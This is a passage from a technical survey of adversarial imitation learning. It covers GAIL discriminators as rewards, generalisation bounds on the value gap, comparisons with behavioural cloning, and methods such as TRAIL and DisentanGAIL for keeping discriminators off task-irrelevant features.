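A learner can succeed with such a reward. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) compares several methods on a small problem where the best policy is known. During training, GAIL's discriminator treated all the learner's actions as wrong, including the optimal ones, and its reward was noisy. GAIL still reached the expert's policy with every dataset size, from 5 to 100 samples. The paper's own method, which estimates a fixed reward from the region the expert's behaviour covers, reached that policy faster.

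The opposing view predates GAIL. Ng and Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) illustrates this with route planning. With 1,000 junctions and four roads at each, a policy for reaching one destination needs 4,000 entries, one for each road at each junction. Policies for all 1,000 destinations need 4 million. A reward function that assigns a penalty to each road needs only 4,000, and a planner can use it to find a route to any destination, including ones that no driver in the data chose.

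On this view, GAIL's discriminator doesn't deserve to be called a reward. Fu and colleagues call it unsuitable as one because it outputs 0.5 everywhere once the learner has succeeded. Their remedy changes what the network has to learn:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking the action, which the algorithm already knows, so only f is learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5, but that now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability, so f = log π_E(a|s). D is then the same for every action, but f is still higher for actions the expert is more likely to take.

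Suppose the expert in the corridor steps right 90% of the time and stays put 10% of the time. Walking from cell 2 to cell 6 takes four steps to the right, so f adds up to 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. One step right followed by three waits gives −7.01. Unlike the flat D, f gives the path to the goal a higher total. But it rewards stepping right because the expert did so, not because cell 6 is the goal, so it has the same weakness as the reward that failed from cell 8. Fu and colleagues therefore split f further, to separate the task's reward from the effects of the environment's dynamics.

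In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) go further and question whether separating expert from non-expert behaviour is the right objective. They argue that in a navigation task the reward should rise as an agent approaches the goal from anywhere, whereas a reward learned by separation tends to be high only close to the demonstrations. In the corridor, minus the distance to cell 6 would be a reward that rises in this way. From cell 8, walking to the goal and staying there earns −3 and waiting earns −10, so the agent walks to the goal. This reward would be wrong as a discriminator against the first learner, since it ranks cell 3 well below cell 5 when the optimal D is 1 at both. Their method drops the classification objective and adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the expert's actions.

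The two camps also train differently. Classical inverse reinforcement learning optimises the policy fully each time the reward changes, as Sapora and colleagues explain, so every candidate reward gets something close to the retraining test, and an engineer can keep the one that produced the best policy. In the corridor, that would be the discriminator from the fourth row. GAIL takes small policy steps, which greatly reduces interaction with the environment, but no single discriminator trains a policy by itself. Sapora and colleagues found that rewards from such methods often fail at retraining even in the original environment.

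In character animation, the case for reuse is practical. A common method, adversarial motion priors (AMP), uses a discriminator to judge whether a simulated body moves naturally. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, object that most such discriminators need retraining for every new controller, so a studio has to keep the original motion recordings indefinitely. They instead use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. They train it on the recordings alone, then freeze it and use it as a reward for many tasks. They report motion comparable in quality to that of adversarial methods. The reward is reusable, but it no longer comes from a discriminator, because the model's training uses none of the learner's behaviour.

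GAIL's position is sound if we keep only the policy. A flat final reward is then not a defect, and even generalising to fresh samples matters less than guiding the learner, since deliberately outdated samples can improve the learner. The position fails if someone freezes the discriminator and trains another policy on it, because GAIL's objective doesn't require a reward that can be reused this way.

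Asking less of the discriminator also helps when demonstrations are scarce. Diwan and colleagues trained a fixed reward on recorded human motion and compared it with AMP. The two methods performed about equally on walking and running, which had dozens of recordings. On the two tasks with a single recording, AMP followed the expert's poses more closely, with average errors of 0.41 against 0.66 on a mummy-style walk and 0.58 against 0.78 on a spinning kick. The researchers attribute this to the discriminator being only a classifier, so it doesn't have to model the expert's whole distribution, which is hard to infer from one recording.

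## What do generalisation bounds for adversarial imitation guarantee?

A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's earns the same return under any reward, but an algorithm can compare only finite samples from the two measures, namely the expert's demonstrations and the learner's state-action pairs. Even when these samples look alike, the learner can do worse than the expert. Theorists measure this shortfall by the value gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's, both under the true reward. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on such a quantity that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the samples.

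### Which distances can samples estimate?

With an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked whether such a divergence can be estimated from samples. They define a distance as generalising if its value between samples from two distributions is close to its value between the distributions themselves.

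The Jensen–Shannon divergence fails this test for continuous data. It allows any discriminator, including the memorising one described earlier, which perfectly separates a distribution from its own sample. The divergence between the two is therefore log 2 (about 0.69), its maximum, however large the sample. Two agents with identical behaviour would look completely different, and a generator that only repeated its training data would look perfect.

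The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It accounts for how close points are, but has a similar problem in high dimensions. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian distribution whose points typically lie at distance 1 from the centre. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a sample drawn from it is at least 1.1, unless the sample size grows faster than any polynomial in the number of dimensions. Independent points from this distribution are about 1.4 apart, so a new point rarely has a sample point nearby.

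A real discriminator cannot represent every function. Arora and colleagues therefore define the neural network distance, which uses only the functions that the network can represent:

d_D(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max over f of [average of f under ρ_E − average of f under ρ_π]

Here f is any function in the discriminator class, and the subscript D stands for that class. The distance is the largest difference in average output that any function in the class produces.

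Take the corridor again, with an expert that walks 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and a learner that walks 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. The true reward is 1 at cell 6, so the expert earns 0.2 per step on average and the learner earns nothing. The distance between them depends on the class:

| Functions in the class | Distance | Function that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0 | None |
| Constants, and "1 in even cells, 0 in odd cells" | 0 | None: both agents spend 60% of their time in even cells |
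| All of these, and the true reward | 0.2 | The true reward |
| Every function between 0 and 1 | 0.8 | 1 in cells 3 to 6, 0 elsewhere |

If the discriminator class contains the true reward, the distance is at least the value gap per step. With the first two classes, the distance is zero even for a learner that never reaches the goal.

Samples can estimate this distance because a network with a limited number of parameters can represent only so many noticeably different functions. For any one function, the average over a sample approaches the true average as the sample grows. If there are few enough of these functions, a moderate sample makes all their averages accurate at once. Arora and colleagues prove that the error stays below ε when the sample size is proportional to p/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of parameters. The dimension of the data does not appear separately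 in this bound.

The same theorem implies that the discriminator class cannot distinguish a distribution from a sample of roughly p/ε² of its points. A generator could therefore repeat only that many examples without being detected. Giving the discriminator more data would not help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

A network with two hidden layers of 100 units that takes the hopper's 11 state and 3 action numbers as input has 11,701 parameters. With ε = 0.1, p/ε² is about 1.2 million, before including an unspecified constant and the logarithmic factor. This theorem therefore cannot explain why GAIL did well on the hopper with about 200 expert pairs.

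### Measuring how much noise a class can fit

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure how flexible a class of functions is, since a large network with tight limits on its weights may be less flexible than a small one without them. Zhang and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. We label each of m data points +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. We multiply each of its outputs by the matching label and average the products. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this average over the coin tosses.

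If the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, some function matches the labels exactly, and the complexity is 1 for any number of distinct points. If the class contains only constants between −1 and 1, the best function can only pick the more common label, and the complexity is about 0.025 for 1,000 points. A low complexity means a good fit to the samples probably reflects a real difference between the agents.

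Zhang and colleagues derive a bound in which the estimation error depends on the complexity of the discriminator class, not on that of the generator. In imitation learning, this means a larger policy network does not increase this part of the error. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the discriminator class also defines the distance used to measure success.

### From the distance to the value gap

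Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, connected the distance to the learner's return. Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value gap ≤ ‖r‖_D/(1 − γ) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The argument has three steps. First, the value gap equals the difference in average true reward under the two occupancy measures, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the value gap is 100 times that difference.

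The next step in the proof is to write the true reward r as a weighted sum of functions in the discriminator class plus a constant. The constant cancels because it adds the same amount to both agents' averages. Each remaining function contributes at most the absolute value of its weight times d_D, provided the class contains the negative of each of its functions. The coefficient ‖r‖_D is the smallest possible total of these absolute values, so the gap is at most ‖r‖_D × d_D/(1 − γ). If the class contains r itself, the coefficient is at most 1. The theorem does not apply if r cannot be written this way.

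Finally, the proof bounds the true distance by what training achieves on samples. The approximation error is the smallest distance to the demonstrations that any available policy could reach. The optimisation error is how far training stops short of that policy. The estimation error covers the difference between samples and true occupancies:

2 × (complexity on expert samples) + 2 × (complexity on learner samples) + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m)

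Here m is the number of state-action pairs from each agent, and Δ is the largest size that a discriminator's output can take.

This example uses γ = 0.99, Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ‖r‖_D = 1, and includes only the last term of the estimation error. With rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no value gap can exceed 200.

| State-action pairs, m | Bound on the value gap |
|---|---|
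| 200 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 |

Getting the bound below 1 would take about 5.3 million pairs, and including the omitted terms would only raise these figures. The first row assumes about as much expert data as GAIL had in that hopper experiment. The actual gap could be much smaller than 163, but a bound that large gives almost no assurance. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for guaranteeing how well a particular learner will perform.

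An engineer also can't calculate the full bound in advance, because the coefficient ‖r‖_D depends on the true reward, which is unknown in imitation learning. The optimisation error can be large, since the theorem doesn't ensure that alternating updates find a good policy. Xu, Li and Yu also analyse GAIL as if it minimised the neural network distance, but its cross-entropy loss corresponds to a related but different distance.

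### How large should the discriminator class be?

A smaller discriminator class has a lower Rademacher complexity, so it needs fewer samples, but it may miss differences between the expert and the learner that affect value. In Xu, Li and Yu's extreme example, the class contains only constant functions, so the measured distance is always zero even though the value gap can be large.

Less extreme classes pay through ‖r‖_D. In the corridor, suppose the class contains step functions, which are 0 up to some cell and 1 from there on, together with their negatives. The true reward is the step that starts at cell 6 minus the step that starts at cell 7, so the coefficient is 2. Now replace the steps by ramps, which are 0 up to some cell k and then rise by 1/8 per cell. The reward becomes

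8 × (ramp from 5) − 16 × (ramp from 6) + 8 × (ramp from 7)

and the coefficient is 32. With a million pairs, the sampling term alone then allows a gap of about 74, where a class containing the reward itself would allow 2.3. Ramps can express the true reward, but only as a small difference between large quantities, so a small error in each average can hide a large error in the return.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Even a class of networks with a single ramp-shaped neuron can in principle tell any two distributions apart, because weighted sums of such neurons can approximate any continuous function. But the distance measured with this class may be tiny even when the distributions differ a lot. With m samples, the estimation error in that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If the error is instead measured using every function that stays between −1 and 1 and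 is nowhere too steep, their bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+3)), where d is the number of dimensions. For the hopper's 14 numbers, halving that bound takes 2^17 (about 131,000) times as many samples. They get a similarly slow rate when they optimise the stricter distance directly, so the slow rate comes from that distance rather than from the small class.

Researchers usually shrink a large class with a regulariser, such as a penalty on steep functions, instead of choosing a small network. In theory, some intermediate class size is best, but the theory does not identify it. Xu, Li and Yu note that removing layers should tighten their bound, but they saw no significant effect on GAIL's performance.

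### Counting trajectories instead of pairs

The figures above treat state-action pairs as independent draws. Consecutive pairs from a hopping robot are nearly identical, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead considers n expert trajectories of T steps each, and assumes that the dependence between pairs in a trajectory decays exponentially with the number of steps between them. The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks and treats alternate blocks as almost independent.

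With n demonstrated trajectories of T steps each, the resulting error scales as 1/√(nT/ζ) times a factor for the complexity of the reward class. Here ζ reflects how many steps it takes for the state to become nearly independent of earlier states. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps with ζ = 50 count as 200 samples rather than 10,000.

This bound limits a version of the neural network distance. If the true reward is in the class, it therefore also limits the difference in average reward, but Chen and colleagues do not derive such a limit for rewards outside the class. They also assume that the expert's behaviour follows a steady pattern from the first step, which is roughly true of a robot that walks indefinitely but not of an arm that reaches for a cup once.

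### Does adversarial imitation provably beat cloning?

Xu, Li and Yu also extend the classic quadratic bound on cloning to discounted returns, where the error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99, compared with 100 for GAIL. They construct an example in which cloning does this badly. But the two factors multiply different errors. Cloning's error is a mismatch in actions at states the expert visits, while GAIL's is a mismatch in occupancy, which already includes the effects of earlier mistakes. A small occupancy error can be harder to achieve. Their experiments on three simulated bodies support the comparison when data are scarce. With three expert trajectories, cloning did worse than GAIL as the horizon grew, but with many it was competitive.

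For tasks with a finite number of states and known dynamics, Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond* that whether adversarial imitation provably generalises better than cloning depends on the task. In some tasks, adversarial imitation needs more demonstrations than cloning, because matching occupancies can leave the learner's action undetermined even in a state the expert has visited.

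Suppose an episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability and lasts one step, and the expert always goes left. By chance, seven of ten demonstrations start in A and three in B, so the recorded occupancies are 0.7 for "left in A" and 0.3 for "left in B". The learner will start in B half the time whatever it does. If it always goes left, its occupancy of "left in B" is 0.5. If it goes left in B only 60% of the time, that occupancy is 0.3, with 0.2 on "right in B". When the discriminator class contains every function between 0 and 1, the distance to the demonstrations is 0.2 in both cases. The adversarial objective therefore doesn't favour the correct behaviour, while a cloning algorithm learns to go left in B from the three demonstrations that start there.

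Other tasks strongly favour adversarial imitation. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) describe tasks in which a wrong action leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave, much as a fall ends an episode for the hopper. They prove that the value gap is then at most about √(S/N) or 1, whichever is smaller, regardless of the horizon, where S is the number of states and N the number of expert trajectories. Even with a single demonstration, the learner would lose at most about one step's reward in a 1,000-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1.

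This happens because the learner also has to match the expert's occupancy at later steps. Suppose the learner is in a state that no demonstration contains, so the demonstrations don't show which action to take there. One action leads to states that the expert visits later, and the other leads to the bad state, which the expert never visits. The learner has to choose the first action to match the expert's later occupancy. The final step is the only one with no later expert behaviour to match.

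In this result, the policy acts correctly in an unrecorded state because of the dynamics, although the discriminator has learned nothing about the right action there. The result doesn't depend on a small discriminator class, since the distance it uses allows every function between 0 and 1, or on a neural network that extends a pattern to new states. The learner's good behaviour in new states is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator generalises.

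The same paper proves that the advantage disappears in a different class of tasks, where an agent stays in its first state throughout. Later steps then give no guidance, so the worst-case gap again grows in proportion to the horizon. The paper also argues that bounds built on estimation error, including Theorem 2, are loose because they treat the errors at different steps as unrelated. In its experiments, the value gap could be very small even when the estimate of the expert's occupancy was poor.

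### What later work says about demonstrations

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extends the comparison with cloning to general function classes. Its algorithm, MB-AIL, learns a reward from the demonstrations and a model of the dynamics from its own interactions with the environment. The table below gives the number of expert trajectories each approach needs for a value gap of ε, ignoring constants, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. N_Π is the number of candidate policies, N_R is the number of candidate rewards, and σ² is the variance of the return. The cloning figures come from Foster, Block and Misra.

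| Expert | Dynamics | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log N_Π / ε | log N_R / ε |
| Deterministic | Random | log N_Π / ε | σ² log N_R / ε² |
| Random | Either | σ² log N_Π / ε² | σ² log N_R / ε² |

For ε = 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and 1/ε² is 10,000. Cloning therefore has the advantage in the middle row, where the expert always makes the same choice but the environment is unpredictable. Cloning only has to copy the choices, while an adversarial learner has to estimate how often chance leads to each state, as in the example with A and B. Adversarial imitation has the advantage when there are far fewer plausible rewards than plausible policies. With only one candidate reward, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

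Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that interaction with the environment can't fully replace expert data. On a family of hard tasks they constructed, every imitation algorithm, including those that interact, needs at least about σ²/ε² demonstrations.

In the MB-AIL experiments, cloning, GAIL and MB-AIL learned from the same 64 expert trajectories on the humanoid. Averaged over three runs, cloning earned a return of about 343, GAIL 1,614 and MB-AIL 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885. Because the expert data was the same, a shortage of demonstrations can't explain why GAIL did so much worse than MB-AIL. The gap more likely comes from how well each method used its interaction and optimised its policy, which Theorem 2 includes in the optimisation error.

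*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proves a faster rate, but for a different quantity. It introduces Dually Regularized AIL, which adds two penalties to the imitation objective, one for moving the policy away from a fixed reference policy and one for large rewards. After K episodes of interaction and with N demonstrations, the gap in this regularised objective is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as many demonstrations and episodes reduce such a bound by a factor of about ten, compared with about three for a bound that shrinks as one over the square root. The rate is faster because the penalties add curvature to the objective, which the proof uses to offset much of the sampling error.

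The regularised gap measures how close training has come to the solution of the penalised problem, which need not be the expert's policy. For example, in a single choice between two actions, the expert might always pick the first while the reference policy picks each half the time. If both penalties have strength 1, the reward penalty weights the two agents equally, and rewards are limited to between −1 and 1, then the regularised gap is zero at the exact solution, but the learner picks the expert's action only about 74% of the time. Weaker penalties bring the solution closer to the expert but loosen the bound. Zhou and colleagues therefore state that their rate does not carry over to the ordinary value gap and does not contradict the 1/ε² lower bounds for random experts.

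### What the bounds say about a new state

Theorem 2 bounds the learner's average performance in the environment where it trained, but not the error of the discriminator's output at any particular state. Every average in the neural network distance weights a state by how often the expert or the learner visits it, so changing a discriminator's output in the corridor's unvisited cells 7 and 8 does not change the bound. Even in a visited state, a large error can have little effect on the average. If an agent spends 0.1% of its time there, an error of 1 in the output shifts that agent's average by only 0.001.

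A small estimation error means that, for every function in the class, the average output on new pairs from the same expert and the same learner will be close to the average on the recorded pairs. This is a weaker form of the fresh-sample target, since the averages can be right while the density ratio at individual points is wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover a new policy trained on a frozen discriminator, because that policy has its own occupancy measure and the bound uses no samples from it. It doesn't cover a change in the dynamics either, since that also alters the occupancy measures.

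The theorem also doesn't determine which function in the class training will return. If the learner matches the expert exactly, every function has the same average under both occupancy measures, so all of them, including the constants, give a distance of zero. The value gap is then also zero, but the final discriminator could be any function in the class.

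## When does a discriminator rely on features irrelevant to the task?

Many functions may separate the expert's data from the learner's, and some of them use details irrelevant to the task. If the expert's camera images come from a brighter room than the learner's, brightness alone identifies the expert. A discriminator that uses brightness classifies the data correctly, because the labels record who acted, but its output doesn't help the learner do the task. Researchers call such details spurious features. Actions can also contain them. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the size of the actions alone may have separated the two agents.

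*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) argues that the discriminator relies more on irrelevant features as the learner improves. Early in training, the discriminator can tell the learner from the expert by how well each does the task. Once the learner does the task almost as well as the expert, only incidental differences remain.

Suppose the task is to lift a block. The block is in the air in 80% of the expert's images. The background is bright in 80% of the expert's images and 20% of the learner's, whatever the block is doing. The density ratio is then the product of a block factor and a background factor, so the logit is the sum of two terms. The background term stays at +1.39 for a bright image and −1.39 for a dark one. The block term shrinks as the learner improves:

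| Learner's images with the block in the air | Block term, block in the air | Block term, block on the table | Best accuracy from the block alone | Best accuracy from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.77 | −1.56 | 87.5% | 80% |
| 40% | 0.69 | −1.10 | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 80% |

An ideal discriminator's output also flattens as the learner's behaviour approaches the expert's, so the shrinking block term is not itself a fault. The background term can also be harmless. A background the learner can't change shifts an ideal logit reward by the same amount whether or not the block is in the air, so lifting the block still gets a higher reward.

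The harm is clearest when the background separates the agents completely. If all the expert's images are bright and all the learner's are dark, the optimal D is 0 on every image the learner produces. The reward −log(1 − D), which Żołna and colleagues use, is then zero whether or not the learner lifts the block. The cross-entropy loss also changes the network in proportion to its prediction error, so once brightness has reduced that error to almost nothing, the network learns little about the block.

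If a discriminator recognises generated images because they are too dark, the image generator can brighten them, since it controls every pixel. But Żołna and colleagues point out that a robot can't change the lighting or the starting positions of objects.

### Evidence from robot arms

Żołna and colleagues tested their account on simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Their discriminator saw camera images but not the expert's actions. They scored each 200-step episode by the number of steps in which the task was solved, and used this score only for evaluation.

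In the simplest task, the arm lifts a red block. A harder version adds a green and a blue block that play no part in the task. A strengthened form of GAIL scored about 165 on the simplest task and about 30 with the extra blocks. According to the paper, the discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations.

Two checks support this explanation. In the first, the researchers recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified the new ones as the learner's. This shows that the discriminator had memorised the training demonstrations, but not which features it had memorised. In the second check, the learner's training episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the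 discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the learner from the demonstrator. The learner then did much better, even though its evaluation still used new positions. Copying also stopped the discriminator from using the red block's position, but GAIL had done well when the red block was the only one, so the extra blocks are the likelier cause of the problem.

Another experiment tested whether the learner's successful episodes push the discriminator towards spurious features. If they do, keeping them out of its training data should help. The researchers ended a learner's episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. With this early stopping, which also strengthened GAIL in the block-lifting comparison, GAIL reached human-level performance at lifting a block, stacking it and putting it in a box. It still failed completely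 at a harder insertion task.

They also gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every learner image a reward of 0, to see how much a learner could achieve with a wholly spurious discriminator. On the simple lifting task, the learner reached about half the score of their own method. With the extra blocks, it scored below 5. It could learn something from this reward only because the algorithm mixed the demonstrations, which earned a reward of 1, into the learner's own experience.

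### Why more demonstrations may not help

The extra blocks are a spurious feature only because the sample is small. Their positions come from the same distribution for both agents, so the true density ratio for positions is 1 and the optimal discriminator ignores them. More demonstrations would make the positions harder to memorise and bring the discriminator closer to that optimum.

More demonstrations don't help when the incidental feature is present in all of them. Żołna and colleagues tested this by giving the expert's gripper a different colour from the learner's, as might happen when a real robot gets scratched or worn after the recordings. GAIL's performance dropped, even with early stopping and random changes to the images' brightness and contrast. The density ratio for the colour is not 1, and another thousand demonstrations with the same gripper would only confirm that colour identifies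 the expert. A discriminator that relied on colour would still meet the fresh-sample target, because new data from the same two agents would show the same difference.

*CIVIL* (2025) makes a related argument about imitation policies. A robot has to reach for a cup, and its recordings also show a bowl whose position is correlated with the cup's. In the extreme case, the bowl's position x_bowl always equals the cup's position x_cup, measured from suitable reference points. A policy that moves to w₁x_cup + w₂x_bowl then fits the recordings perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The correct weights (1, 0) fit no better than (0, 1), which make the robot follow the bowl, and more recordings of the same kind can't distinguish them. The two policies act differently only when someone moves the bowl independently of the cup.

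The same ambiguity applies to rewards. Suppose every demonstration shows a raised block under a lit lamp, and every learner recording shows a block on the table under an unlit lamp. The task could be to lift the block or to switch on the lamp. Either task would produce these data, so an algorithm needs more information to decide which feature matters.

Żołna and colleagues draw on research into causality to conclude that general-purpose regularisation can't always stop a discriminator from relying on irrelevant features. Regularisation limits the discriminator's complexity, but the irrelevant feature may be the simpler one to learn, and strong regularisation would then make matters worse. With the extra blocks, the discriminator also has to read the red block's position from the image, so it can't ignore all positions.

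Their results show that a restriction that uses no information about the task can still help. They trained a small discriminator on top of a randomly initialised image network with fixed weights. With early stopping, this version beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, probably because the fixed network made the blocks' positions harder to extract. It still scored clearly below the method they designed for the problem.

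### Examples of what to ignore

That method, TRAIL, supplies the missing information through two extra sets of images, one from the expert's episodes and one from the learner's. The designer chooses images that show no task behaviour, so any difference between the two sets must be irrelevant to the task. By default, TRAIL uses the first ten images of each episode, before either agent has made much progress. Images of a robot acting at random in both settings worked about as well.

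The discriminator maximises

G(expert images, learner images) − c × G(extra expert images, extra learner images)

where G is GAIL's usual objective, the negative of the cross-entropy loss. The switch c is 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the extra images correctly, and 0 otherwise. If the discriminator uses gripper colour, for example, it will classify most of the extra images correctly. The second term then pushes it to give up that cue, and switches off when its accuracy on those images falls below 50%.

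The table gives approximate scores for lifting the red block, based on each run's best result in the first 12 hours of training. Image augmentation means random changes such as cropping, rotation and altered brightness.

| Task | Image augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block only | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Red block only | No | 115 | 165 |
| With extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
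| With extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With extra blocks and augmentation, TRAIL scored six times as high as GAIL. Both methods used early stopping, so the gain comes from the constraint. But the constraint wasn't enough by itself, since TRAIL scored only about 10 without augmentation. TRAIL also reached expert-level performance on two other stacking tasks and an insertion task, and it worked despite the changed gripper colour.

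The method depends on a good choice of extra images. Performance gradually declined when the researchers used more than the first 20 images of each episode, presumably because the later images showed some task behaviour, which the constraint then trained the discriminator to ignore. Using only early images can also leave out irrelevant differences that the discriminator should ignore, such as a difference between a human operator's movements and the learner's that appears only near the end of an episode.

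### Features whose reliability varies

A different approach is to compare demonstrations from several settings, such as different experts or recording sites, and keep only the features that predict the label equally well in all of them. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, define spurious features as those that do not generalise outside the training set. The standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by the background and fails on a cow in a desert. They extend this example with a camera operator whose reward is the classifier's output. The operator may film empty grass, much as a learner may seek states that look like the expert's but involve no useful behaviour.

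Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. For each setting e, it multiplies the logit h by a number w and measures how the loss would respond to a small change in w:

penalty_e = (slope of loss_e(w × h) at w = 1)²

The penalty for a setting is zero if making the discriminator slightly more or less confident would not improve its predictions there. Suppose a feature indicates the right label 90% of the time at one recording site and 60% at another. With equal amounts of data from both, it is right 75% of the time, so the best logit is ±1.10. This is not confident enough for the first site and too confident for the second, so the slopes are −0.16 and +0.16, and each site adds a penalty of about 0.027. A feature that is right 75% of the time at both sites adds no penalty. A large enough weight λ on the penalty pushes the discriminator towards the second feature.

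This works only if the discriminator's data come from different settings and the spurious feature is more reliable in some than in others. A gripper colour that identifies the expert in every setting is not penalised. The slope must also be calculated separately for each setting, because pooling the two sites' data makes it zero for both features in the example.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest that stored data from earlier versions of the learner can provide the variety. It seems doubtful that this would remove features like brightness. In the block-lifting example, the link between the block and the label weakens as the learner improves, while the link between brightness and the label stays the same. A penalty that treated each version of the learner as a separate setting would therefore discourage the discriminator from using the block.

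In a two-dimensional navigation task, ten demonstrations came from experts that passed through different intermediate goals. Only 16 of the 32 penalised versions of GAIL and AIRL in the paper's table did better than their unpenalised counterparts, although the paper describes the penalty's effect as consistently positive.

The results on simulated robots are stronger. When the policy learned from stored data, the penalty raised GAIL's score on a four-legged robot from 2,163 to 4,291, almost equal to the expert's 4,304. On the half-cheetah, the score rose from 942 to 2,353, far below the expert's 9,019. These tests had no deliberately added spurious feature, so the gains may come from a general regularising effect.

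In a follow-up study, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner of a grid, with many more demonstrations of one route than another. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning overfitted to the recorded routes, while the penalised version learned a reward that reflected the groups' shared goal. On simulated robots, however, the penalty had no significant effect during adversarial training. It helped only when the researchers trained new policies on the finished reward, and the best λ differed from task to task.

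*Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to label the settings. Its method splits each observation into a state code and a noise code, and gives only the state code to the discriminator and policy. It then searches for small changes to the noise code that most alter the state code once the observation is rebuilt, and trains the network so that these changes affect the state code less. In tests with three artificial spurious inputs, the method did better in unseen settings than methods that had the labels. The demonstrations still came from five different settings, and the method assumes that the task-relevant features stay the same in all of them.

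### Different viewpoints and bodies

When a robot learns from videos of another robot, every image of the expert can differ from the learner's own in ways irrelevant to the task, such as the robot's colour, an extra joint or the camera angle. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, call each agent's combination of body and surroundings its domain. Their method, DisentanGAIL, compresses each image into a short code and limits how much that code reveals about the domain. The discriminator receives only the codes of the four latest images.

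The information an image's code carries about its domain can be measured in bits. If half the images come from the expert's domain and half from the learner's, identifying an image's domain takes 1 bit. Limiting the code to zero bits about the domain would also remove information about the task. Suppose the expert is at the goal in 8 of 12 images and the learner in 2 of 12. An image at the goal then has an 80% chance of being the expert's, and knowing whether the agent is at the goal gives about 0.2 bits of information about the domain. A code with no information about the domain therefore couldn't record whether the agent is at the goal.

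DisentanGAIL therefore sets two limits on how much information the code may carry about the domain. For the demonstrations and the learner's current behaviour, the limit is 0.99 bits. This is loose, since a code within it could still identify the domain with fewer than one error in 1,000. For recordings of both agents acting at random, the limit is 0.001 bits. Neither agent is attempting the task in these recordings, so the method treats any difference between the recordings as irrelevant. TRAIL uses images of random behaviour for the same reason.

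The table shows DisentanGAIL's results when body and appearance both differed, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the expert. The scores are the best reached during training, averaged over repeated runs.

| Task | Both limits | No random-behaviour data | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a simple arm | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
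| Hopper | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Pushing an object | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Striking a ball | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The random-behaviour data helped on every task, but least on balancing and the half-cheetah. The differences between the bodies were small, such as an extra joint in the hopper's thigh.

DisentanGAIL fails when the domains differ more. In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a half-cheetah to run from videos of a two-legged walker. DisentanGAIL scored 0.06, and their own method, DIFF-IL, scored 4.54. DIFF-IL removes domain information first from single images and then from sequences. It also needs random behaviour from both domains, and it gives higher scores to images that resemble later moments of a demonstration. This adds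 the assumption that later moments are closer to success, which would be wrong for a demonstration that finishes the task and then returns the arm to its starting position.

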